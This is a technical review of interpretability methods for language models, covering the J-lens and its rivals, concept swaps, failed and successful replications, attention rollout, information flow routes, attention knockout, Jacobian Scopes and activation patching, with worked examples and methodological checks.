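A lens's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. One easy control is to shuffle the answers, so that "Japan" is the target for the planet question and "Mars" is the target for the sushi question. Any remaining hits come from words the lens favours on every prompt. Researchers should also run the older lenses on the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt, because it is easy to read too much into small differences in totals.

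*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the J-lens and the logit lens on Minerva-7B by counting the prompts where each lens detected a token that the model had suppressed. The J-lens was ahead at every depth, but never by more than four prompts. In the first third of the layers, the J-lens detected the token on 14 prompts and the logit lens on 12. Only the J-lens succeeded on six of these prompts and only the logit lens on four, a difference the paper treats as noise. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the totals were 25 and 21, and the J-lens found everything that the logit lens did. The paper takes this as a clear win for the J-lens, but the two lenses differed on only four prompts, and if each were a coin toss, the J-lens would win all four one time in 16.

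A shared benchmark would remove some of these choices. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) recommends one called WorkspaceBench, which covers lenses of this kind.

### Where the J-lens gets its lead

The J-lens paper reports that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the J-lens, though somewhat less reliably, and that the two agree closely in the last several layers. It finds the tuned lens less useful than either.

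The paper also scores several variants of the J-lens. Nanda points out that one variant, which counts only an activation's effect on the next token, scores only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens therefore comes from counting later tokens.

Nanda's example is the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model recalls "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word.

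The usual argument for the J-lens is that it corrects for coordinates that change from layer to layer. The next-token variant makes the same correction, so it should have kept most of the J-lens's lead if coordinates were the main problem.

The scores may understate how much the correction helps, though. The J-lens's developers say that, from reading the lists directly, the next-token variant is better than the logit lens in earlier layers, such as the late middle ones. Nanda suggests that the evaluations don't show this because an intermediate concept usually stays in the activations until the late layers, where the logit lens works well and can still score a hit.

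*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the Jacobians are largest when the source and target positions are the same or close together, and at a few particular positions in the text. Effects on distant tokens therefore contribute little to the size of the average, yet effects on later tokens seem to provide most of the benefit. Both could be true if the later effects are weak but consistently point toward the same concept. The paper proposes a relevant experiment, in which the same-position Jacobians are removed and a lens is built from the rest.

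The scores are also not very sensitive to how well the lens is fitted. According to Nanda, even a J-lens fitted on a single passage scores fairly well on the paper's evaluations, so a decent score is weak evidence of a good fit.

### Scores for the R-lens and the J++ lens

On the five kinds of prompt, the R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest ordinary model tested or on the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that runs only some of its MLPs for each token. It scored higher on every other model, both over all layers and over the first half, and its lead grew with model size. The lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

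The DeepSeek result may slightly overstate the R-lens's lead over the J-lens. That model has one MLP per layer that always runs, and the R-lens's developers tried multiplying its contribution by several constants. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* lists a constant of 4 as the winner. The J-lens used standard gradients and had no such constant to tune. If the developers chose the constant using the same prompts as the final comparison, some of the R-lens's lead comes from that choice. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has matched pairs of lenses for eight models, which can be used to rerun the comparison on new prompts.

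Much of the R-lens's advantage over the J-lens is that it shows concepts in earlier layers. In the sushi prompt, "Japan" appears at layer 2 instead of layer 14, and in the Michael Jordan prompt, "basketball" appears on "Jordan" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. Occasionally the R-lens shows a concept that the J-lens never does. On "Verona", it ranks "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranks it in the top thousand. But most concepts show up in later layers with either lens, so the developers recommend the R-lens more for following a computation through the layers than for checking whether a concept is there at all.

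Like "Japan" at "sushi", "basketball" at "Jordan" is probably just an association, since the model hasn't yet received the words "plays the sport of".

In early layers, R-lens lists also contain fewer meaningless tokens than J-lens lists, which include strings of asterisks and fragments such as "euw" and "zinho". But many early R-lens readouts are coherent without being informative, because they just repeat the current word or give a closely related one, such as "fifth" after "fourth".

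To roughly estimate the earliest layer at which any lens could show a concept, the developers trained linear probes to tell ten items apart, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the first layer where accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens came closer to this layer than the J-lens did. The developers treat the estimate cautiously, and they are right to. With landmarks, the R-lens showed the concept before the probe reached 99%, which would be impossible if the probe marked the earliest possible layer. Also, a probe can tell Michael Jordan from nine other athletes without any information about basketball.

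The developers then tested whether the model uses these directions. For 30 two-hop questions, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token of the prompt. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the removal, and another model graded them. Removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction on every model, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the experiment was limited to the first half of the layers.

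This is better evidence than the readout scores because it suggests the early R-lens directions have something to do with the answer. But general damage to the model can also lower accuracy, so a random-direction control or a swap would strengthen the evidence.

The J++ lens needs more careful testing, because its weights do come from prompts with known intermediate concepts. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the method sets its cluster weights so that the lens shows the hidden step in questions like "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" A lens tuned on such questions should do well on similar ones, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey's report that it beats the J-lens and the R-lens is most informative for kinds of questions not used in the tuning.

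Petrowitsch and colleagues provide some evidence from a task unrelated to two-hop questions. They used lenses to work out what fine-tuning had changed in a model's weights. The J++ lens ranked the right word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings.

### Swapping one concept for another

The strongest evidence for the J-lens comes from swaps like the one that turned a spider's eight legs into an ant's six. The arithmetic is simple. Take the J-lens vectors for "Japan" and "Spain" at some layer, and find the amounts a and b for which a × Japan + b × Spain comes closest to the activation h. The swap exchanges the two amounts:

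h′ = h + (a − b) × (Spain − Japan)

If a is 3 and b is 0.5, the swap adds 2.5 units of "Spain" and removes 2.5 units of "Japan". It leaves the part of h at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The experimenters make this swap at every token position.

On two-hop questions, the swap gave the predicted answer in 70% of trials on both Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It did less well in a broader test, which applied the same swap to several questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Replacing "France" with "China" should change all three answers. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

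Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The paper found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the activation. Some of this follows from the formula, because the swap hardly changes anything when a is close to b. So a failed swap on a weak readout gives little evidence about whether the model uses the concept. The paper leaves open whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or represents them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

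The most convincing cases are those where the swapped word has no fixed connection to the new output. In one, the model had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The lens showed "fight" before the line began, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap also affected the word before the rhyme.

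In another case, the prompt contained a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, followed by a statement that the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad and a request to choose again. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging them flipped the choice in both directions. "Repeat" has no general link to the letter A, which was only the last choice in this prompt.

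### Rival explanations

Nanda considers two simpler explanations of the two-hop results. For the question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, "Paris" might be roughly the sum of a general "Frenchness" direction and a "capital city" direction. The model could then compute both at the same time and add them, without first identifying France. Swapping the vector for "France" would still change the answer, because that vector contains Frenchness.

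The other, simpler explanation is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be similar, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. The J-lens paper raises the same worry about "spider" and "8".

Both explanations imply that swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, and at the same depth. The paper compared the two swaps at different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier (the median over successful trials), so the model seems to have a range of layers where the intermediate concept already matters but the answer isn't present yet. Nanda considers this good evidence against both explanations.

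A related experiment defined the concepts without using the lens. The experimenters built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that all implied it, such as different descriptions of China, and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split this vector into a part that a combination of 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part was only about 10 to 15% of the vector by variance. Yet swapping it gave the predicted answer in 61% of 90 trials, almost the same as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder worked in 28%. When the experimenters also held the J-lens part at its original values, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the concept there, the figure fell to 6%.

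The arithmetic prompt tests the order of the steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, none of the values 21, 42 and 49 shows up in the first third of Claude Opus 4.5. They then rise together and, with layers numbered up to 100, begin to separate at around layer 71. 21 reaches the top of the list first, 42 follows about eight layers later, and 49 gets there only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the model depends on these values at the same depths. Nanda adds that the bands also appear without any lens, using vectors made from average differences between activations, which makes it hard to dismiss them as a product of the method. Their sharpness is less certain because the paper measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, so a gap of eight layers spans only about two measurements.

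Nanda is less sure about the claim that the model works in English when the prompt is in another language. English tokens may tend to get more extreme scores, perhaps because they are more common in training, and they would then appear more often in a top-ten list whatever the model was doing. The shuffled control would reveal this bias if it included prompts in several languages.

### Replications on open models

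Anthropic shared a draft of the paper with Nanda, who repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They report replicating the paper's core claims. In its introduction to the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Anthropic says only that the three replicated some of the findings. Blank also worked on the R-lens, so the replication and the R-lens study are not fully independent.

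One result in the replication counts against the J-lens paper's argument. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, as the rival explanations predict. Qwen may take shortcuts on those questions that Claude doesn't, or the swap may be cruder on Qwen. Either way, a successful swap on an open model needs to be compared with an answer swap before anyone treats it as evidence of two steps.

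The team also investigated the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" that the lens had shown on ambiguous sentences. On lines of poetry, words like "song" or "poem" appeared shortly after these tokens, but the team couldn't say whether the right genre usually follows in other contexts. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context, more than the comparison runs did. The team calls this preliminary and chose its example completions by hand, but the result is a reasonable sign that the lens can reveal things nobody was looking for.

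*A Bag of Concepts* (2026) tests whether lens readouts keep track of which concept plays which role. Before the main experiment, the experimenters swapped two identities in Qwen 3.6 27B and two Gemma 3 models, looking for a swap strength that would raise the probability of the other identity by at least 0.05. The largest rise was 0.0048. The lenses for Qwen and the smaller Gemma model were fitted on 1,000 passages, so a lack of data is an unlikely cause. The task is quite different from a two-hop question, so the result doesn't contradict Nanda's replication on the same Qwen model, but it does show that swaps that work for factual recall may do almost nothing on other tasks.

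### The failed replication on GPT-2

The clearest negative result comes from the attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2. On GPT-2 Small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 Medium, it did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two lenses' median ranks for the right token were 220 and 221, a negligible difference in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

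This test measured how high each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens usually ranked it in the first few dozen, even in early layers. The J-lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers and near the top only in the last two. The code seems sound, because setting the Jacobian to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed derivatives matched the effect of small changes to the network to within about one part in a million.

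Predicting the next token is the wrong target for a J-lens. In the sushi prompt, a lens that shows "Japan" is working correctly, but it would score lower on this test because it doesn't show "originated". The tuned lens, which is trained on the model's final prediction, would probably score well, even though it is the worst of the three at showing intermediate concepts.

A second test was closer to what the J-lens is for. It measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places further on. The J-lens again did worse, by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 Small (a nat is a unit of log probability, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000). On GPT-2 Medium, the gap was about 5 nats for the nearest token and a little over 7 from the third onwards. By these figures, the gap was smaller on the larger model, although the write-up describes it as widening with model size. The gap did vary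 more between near and distant tokens on the larger model. The second test's result is harder to dismiss than the first, although most of the next five words in ordinary text are not concepts that the model is reasoning with.

GPT-2 is also an odd choice of model. It dates from 2019, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. Its small size alone may not be the problem, since *small models have a global workspace* argues that whether a model has the kind of representations the J-lens is meant to detect depends on modern training methods rather than parameter count. If GPT-2 can't answer two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step, it has no intermediate concepts for a lens to find.

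So the result is weak evidence about whether the J-lens can show intermediate concepts in current models. But it shows that the lens can fail badly on a real transformer, even with correct code, and still return a list of words every time.

### Common tokens and outlier dimensions

Any lens can rank the right token quite high just by favouring common tokens, such as commas and words like "the". The GPT-2 experiments showed how this can happen. GPT-2's last step adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation, and this amount correlates with how common the token is (0.656, where 1 would be a perfect match).

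Subtracting the fixed amounts worsened the logit lens's median rank for the right token at the first layer from 43 to 910, so most of its apparent success there came from common tokens. The J-lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than a random ordering of the vocabulary would give. After the correction, the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

The second warning concerns outlier dimensions, which are a few entries of the activation that take extremely large values. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in each Jacobian, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining numbers belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The lens had stopped responding to the content of the prompt and was scoring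 well on common tokens.

Extreme activations, which are typical of the first few positions in a text, may also explain part of the original failure. In early layers, the J-lens's typical rank for the right token improved from 8,320 to 1,937 when the fit skipped the first 16 positions, and to 408 when it skipped the first 32. Even then, the J-lens did far worse than the logit lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the official J-lens code skips the first 16 positions to avoid these extreme activations.

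Similar problems occur in newer models. On Qwen3.5-4B, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the J-lens ranked the same unrelated tokens too high in many layers. This caused the most trouble when they combined the rankings from all layers, because a token ranked slightly too high in every layer can end up above one ranked at the top in a few layers.

Two quick checks catch most of this. The first counts how many different tokens the lens ranks first across a varied set of prompts. If there are only nine for 60 prompts, something is wrong, even if the lens scores well. The second records how each token ranks on unrelated text and credits the lens only when the token ranks clearly higher on the test prompt.

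Someone with a laptop could run a fairer small-scale test than one on GPT-2. *The Jacobian lens* describes fitting a J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a recent model with 0.8 billion parameters, on 100 passages in about 11 hours. Its fitting code and evaluation prompts are public. The test would use two-hop questions that this model answers correctly, with the intermediate concept as the target instead of the next token.

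## Tracing which tokens the information came from

A lens readout of "Japan" at the last token of the sushi prompt doesn't show whether the information came from "sushi", from "country" or from several tokens at once. Only attention moves information between positions, so it is the natural place to look. Each attention part contains several heads, which work in parallel. At every position, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the earlier ones. If a head at "is" puts a weight of 0.7 on "sushi", that doesn't necessarily mean 70% of the information came from "sushi".

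### Why attention weights mislead

The vector that a head adds at position i is

αᵢ₁·f(x₁) + αᵢ₂·f(x₂) + … + αᵢᵢ·f(xᵢ)

where α is the attention weight, x is the activation at each position and f is a linear map that belongs to the head. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.1 therefore adds less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these vector lengths in BERT. In one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The tokens that separate passages received very large weights, but their vectors tended to be short where the weights were large, so they contributed little. Separators probably receive these weights because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when it has nothing useful to fetch, and placing weight on a separator is harmless.

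Models that generate text show a similar pattern, called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes it as a persistent tendency to give the earliest tokens, often the first, a disproportionate share of attention regardless of their meaning. A heat map of the sushi prompt may well show "is" attending mostly to "The".

Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector corrects for this, but the result still measures only the size of each token's contribution. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) applied such a measure to LLaMA 3 8B and found that the subject of a question contributed strongly to the last token both for correct answers and for one kind of hallucination.

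Including the lengths still leaves two problems. The residual stream carries a position's own vector to the next layer whether or not any head attends to it. Later layers also work on vectors that earlier layers have mixed. By the middle of the model, the activation at "originated" may contain information from "sushi", so a head that attends to "originated" could be collecting sushi's country of origin.

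Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined. It proposed four tests on recurrent networks, an older design, and showed that the alternative weights did poorly on one of the tests even when they reproduced the predictions. So the existence of alternative weights doesn't show that the learned ones are useless.

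One simple test for transformers is to replace an attention head's learned weights with equal ones. If the model still gives the same answer, the heat map of that head's learned attention explains little about the answer.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to deal with the residual stream and the mixing while using nothing except the weights. Let W be a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads. Ignoring the maps f, attention adds W·V to the vectors V, so the layer outputs (W + I)·V, where I is the identity matrix. Rescaling so that each row sums to 1 gives

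A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down:

R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

The entry in row i and column j estimates how much of the final vector at position i comes from input token j. The matrix product sums the weights of all paths between the two, where a path's weight is the product of the weights of its steps.

In an example with two tokens and two layers, the second token gives the first an attention weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. Halving these weights gives 0.3 and 0.1. The first token's share of the second position is then 0.37, made up of 0.1 directly and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 through the earlier layer. Using only the second layer's weights would give 0.2.

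Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the prediction changed. In the top layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw weights. On a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge sentiment, they compared both methods with input gradients instead. The correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights, so neither was much use there.

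Rollout assumes that every layer takes half of its output from the residual stream, that MLPs don't matter, and that all heads count equally. The last assumption is doubtful in GPT-2. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) compared the words a logit lens gives for each head with those it gives for the whole attention sublayer, and found much overlap only for the few heads with the largest outputs.

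Rollout is biased towards early tokens in models that generate text, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the other way round. If the second token in the example splits its attention evenly between itself and the first token in every layer, its own share is multiplied by 0.75 each time. After ten layers, rollout credits 94% to the first token, regardless of the content of either token. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and advised correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to, though their own experiments used models in which tokens can also attend to later ones.

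*AtMan* (2023), which introduces a rival method, tested rollout on generative models and found large artefacts at the last positions of the image input. On a question-answering dataset, rollout identified the relevant text with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan.

A rollout score shows only that the attention weights connect a token to a position. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes its scores as propagation through attention, not the exact path of the activations. One check is to repeat the original test by replacing each token and comparing the resulting ranking with rollout's. Another is to run rollout on unrelated prompts of the same length. If the third token scores highly every time, the score reflects its position.

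### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the vectors themselves. Their method takes one ordinary run of the model and works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the final vector at the last position.
2. Write that vector as the sum that produced it. After an MLP, there are two summands, the MLP's output and the vector that bypassed it. After an attention part, there is one summand for each head and each source token, plus the vector that bypassed attention.
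3. Give each summand a share of the total.
4. Keep the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04.
5. Move to the vectors at the other end of those connections and repeat, down to the input tokens.

The result is a graph of which positions and heads fed the prediction. The share of a summand z in a total y comes from how close the two are:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

share(z, y) = proximity(z, y) ÷ (sum of the proximities of all summands)

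The length ‖·‖ here is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose the summands are (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the total is (3, 1), which has length 4. The first summand is at a distance of 1 from the total and the second at a distance of 3, so their proximities are 3 and 1 and their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

Suppose the summands are (3, 0) and (−2, 1), which partly cancel. The total is (1, 1), with length 2, and both summands are at a distance of 3 from it. Both proximities are therefore zero, and the shares, 0 ÷ 0, are undefined. Adding a third summand, (0, 4), makes the shares computable but hides the problem. The total becomes (1, 5), the first two summands still have zero proximity, and (0, 4) gets a share of 1. Yet removing (3, 0) would change the total to (−2, 5), so (3, 0) determines the sign of the first entry despite having a share of zero. Similarly, if one head writes "Japan"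 and another partly erases it, the method may give both a share of zero.

The score also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the first example by 45 degrees preserves the two vectors' lengths and the angle between them, but changes the shares to 1 and 0. Because the score compares each summand with the whole vector rather than with the part that favours "Tokyo", a large contribution unrelated to the answer can outrank a small one that determines it.

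The threshold can also hide small contributions that add up to a large one. If thirty tokens each supply 3% of a vector, a threshold of 0.04 removes them all, even though together they supply 90% of it. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't measure how a token such as "capital" directs the last position's attention toward a capital.

Still, the routes agree reasonably well with slower methods. One test used sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and leave the model to supply the other. Most of the heads in GPT-2 Small's routes for these sentences were ones that earlier patching experiments had found. The routes also included several heads that were active on almost every prompt, but these disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrasting sentences with three different names. Their method took 5 seconds for a batch of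 50 examples, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

The contrasting prompt has to remove the need for the computation. In another task, GPT-2 Small had to complete a year with a number larger than the one given. When the contrast was a year ending in 01, the same heads stayed important because the model still had to avoid 00. Their importance fell when the contrast was a year ending in 00.

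A route is evidence that, in this run, certain vectors made up most of what reached a position. Researchers can check this by rerunning the method at several thresholds and on a contrasting prompt, and then cutting the connections it found. Circuit benchmarks separately test whether those connections are enough to produce the answer.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout cuts connections between token positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set the score between two chosen positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero in every head. They did this over a window of neighbouring layers and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. A window is necessary because information blocked in one layer may have already crossed in the layer before.

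The experiment used about 1,200 questions for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and included only questions that the model answered correctly. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple". Blocking the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words cut the probability by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The subject's last token mattered most, and the prediction usually stayed the same when only the subject's other tokens were blocked.

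Further experiments suggested that early MLPs add facts about the subject at its last token, where a logit lens shows many related words. Meanwhile, the last position seems to collect the relation, here ownership, and then attend to the subject to extract the matching fact. In 68% of GPT-2's answers, the attention part of at least one layer wrote a vector whose top word was the final answer. Blocking the subject throughout reduced this to 30%. The account therefore rests partly on the logit lens, which has weaknesses in early layers.

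A knockout supports the claim that the answer depends on attention from one position to another, at roughly the layers where that attention was blocked. This is a stronger claim than a heat map or a route can support. But a knockout doesn't show what information moved, so a drop after blocking attention from "is" to "sushi" would look the same whether that attention had carried "Japan" or just "sushi".

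**The first token.** A knockout always strengthens the other connections, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1. Suppose "is" gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token, 0.2 to "sushi" and 0.1 to the rest. Blocking "sushi" raises the first token's weight to 0.875, which probably does little harm, but blocking the first token more than triples the weight on everything else.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position hurt the prediction regardless of which word was there. When they left it visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) found that disrupting attention to the first token harmed recall across the whole input, while disrupting attention to most positions harmed recall only of nearby items. Researchers should therefore either leave the first token visible during a knockout or block it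 separately and report the result.

The results also depend on window size. Blocking the relation words in GPT-2 had no significant effect with a one-layer window, and wider windows made every effect larger. Geva and colleagues found the same two stages at most window sizes from 1 to 21 layers, which is better evidence for the stages than any single percentage.

A small effect is weak evidence that a connection doesn't matter, because the model may have another way to get the answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that must process a name before Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can recall a fact about it. For most facts, they found at least one alternative set that also worked, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. They studied layers, not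 attention connections, but a backup of this kind would also make a knockout appear to have little effect.

Information can also travel indirectly. On the sushi prompt, it could move from "sushi" to "originated" and then to "is", so a knockout of only the direct connection from "sushi" to "is" would miss that route. The control is to block an equal number of other tokens, such as "where", over the same layers.

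It also helps to count both the wrong answers each knockout repairs and the right answers it breaks, as *Back to the Question* (2026) did with a model that irrelevant images had distracted. If a knockout often does both, it may only be disturbing the model.

### Factual recall in newer models

The finding that information moves directly from the subject to the last token has held up fairly well. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar late drop even in Mamba models, which replace ordinary attention with a different mechanism.

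*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) extended the test to facts that change over time, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the answer depends on the year. Blocking the subject from attending to the year in early to middle layers lowered the answer's probability, as did blocking the last position from attending to it from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the relation words from attending to the year had little effect. Information about the year therefore reaches the answer both directly and through the subject. For most questions the models use both routes, so blocking only one would understate how much the year matters.

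The claim that early MLPs supply the facts is less general. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA models fitted the original account, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, early attention contributed more than early MLPs. The paper disabled whole attention and MLP parts, so its result concerns how the subject's vector acquires its facts, not how those facts reach the last token.

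Facts stated in the prompt follow a different pattern from remembered facts. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) found that the model reads such a fact from the position where the prompt states it, and that the subject's position holds no copy. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that two groups of layers in the second half of the model were necessary and sufficient for extracting an entity from the prompt. So a knockout result for remembered facts shouldn't be used as the expected result for a document-reading task.

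Some recent models also need a different procedure. Qwen3.5 mixes ordinary attention with linear attention, which combines earlier tokens into a running memory and has no softmax weights to set to zero. For those layers, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) instead measures how much each group of tokens writes to that memory. Applying knockout only to the ordinary attention layers of such a model still allows the same information to pass through the linear attention layers.

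### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, rank the input tokens by how sensitive the output is to each of them. Let x be a token's input vector, y the final vector at the last position, and J the Jacobian of y with respect to x. The token's influence is

influence = ‖vᵀ·J‖

where v is a direction that the user chooses. Unlike the J-lens, this uses the Jacobian of a single prompt, with no averaging, and one backward pass gives the influence of every token.

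The choice of v determines what the score explains. Semantic Scope uses the unembedding row of one word, such as "Tokyo". Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole set of next-token probabilities. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, which controls how confident the prediction is.

Liu and colleagues tested the rankings by replacing the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and translating German into English, with 1,000 passages each. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and on translation with Gemma 3 4B the older method, integrated gradients,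 was clearly better.

Picking the best of three Scopes for each comparison favors the new method, but Fisher Scope alone had the better average in 11 of the 12 comparisons, so that advantage doesn't explain the result. Most of the margins were small. On story passages with LLaMA 3.2 1B, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, the best older method scored −1.28, and deleting random tokens scored −0.26. Semantic Scope, the natural choice for asking why the model said "Tokyo", beat the best older method in only six of the 12 comparisons.

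The choice of replacement vector affects the results considerably. When Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations, including the one it had lost. But on story passages with Gemma 3 1B, Fisher Scope's score shrank from −1.67 to −0.80, about the same as the older methods, while random deletion scored −0.63. A deletion test should therefore use at least two kinds of replacement.

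A high influence score is evidence that small changes to a token's vector would change the output. It doesn't show which route the information took. The score can also be low for a token whose effect has levelled off, even if removing that token would change the output. Attention sinks can inflate the scores of early tokens. For the sushi prompt, replacing words is a more natural check than deleting them. One can test whether replacing "sushi" with "paella" changes the answer to "Madrid", and whether replacing a low-scoring word with a close synonym leaves the answer the same.

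## Changing activations to test whether information is used

Attention knockouts and deletion tests show that an answer depends on a token or a connection, but they remove all the information it carries at once. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, is more selective. If the two prompts differ only slightly, the information they share stays in place.

### The procedure

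For the sushi question, a suitable clean prompt is "The capital of the country where sushi originated is". The corrupted prompt replaces "sushi" with "paella". Suppose again that every word is one token, so the positions line up.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits for "Tokyo" and "Madrid".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved clean one, such as the residual stream at the food word after layer 14. Let the later layers compute as usual.
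4. Record the two logits again, then repeat for other activations.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Tokyo" minus the logit for "Madrid". Suppose it is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the largest change one would expect:

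recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2.0) ÷ (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75

A logit difference of 2.5 makes "Tokyo" about 12 times as likely as "Madrid", so the patch has flipped the answer even though a quarter of the gap remains.

The scores of different locations don't add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 isn't a location's share of the total. For example, copying the vector at the food word before the first layer scores 1, because that word is the only difference between the prompts, and copying the vector at the last position after the last layer also scores 1.

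Like a knockout, the patch can't show whether "sushi" or "Japan" made the difference. A J-lens swap is narrower because it exchanges only two directions. The patch also can't detect anything that the prompts share. Both prompts here ask for a capital, so the parts of the model that register that request would score about zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the prompt locates the parts that deal with the language.

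### Checking the equipment first

Code that patches the wrong layer still returns plausible numbers, so a few checks should come before any experiment.

1. Run the same prompt twice. The logits should be identical.
2. Run the patching code with nothing to patch. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports checking that this reproduces the unpatched probability exactly.
3. Patch every position of one layer. The later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run, so the recovery must be exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for prompts of equal length with aligned positions, in models where each layer reads only the output of the layer before it.
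4. Apply a patch that should have a large effect and confirm that it does.

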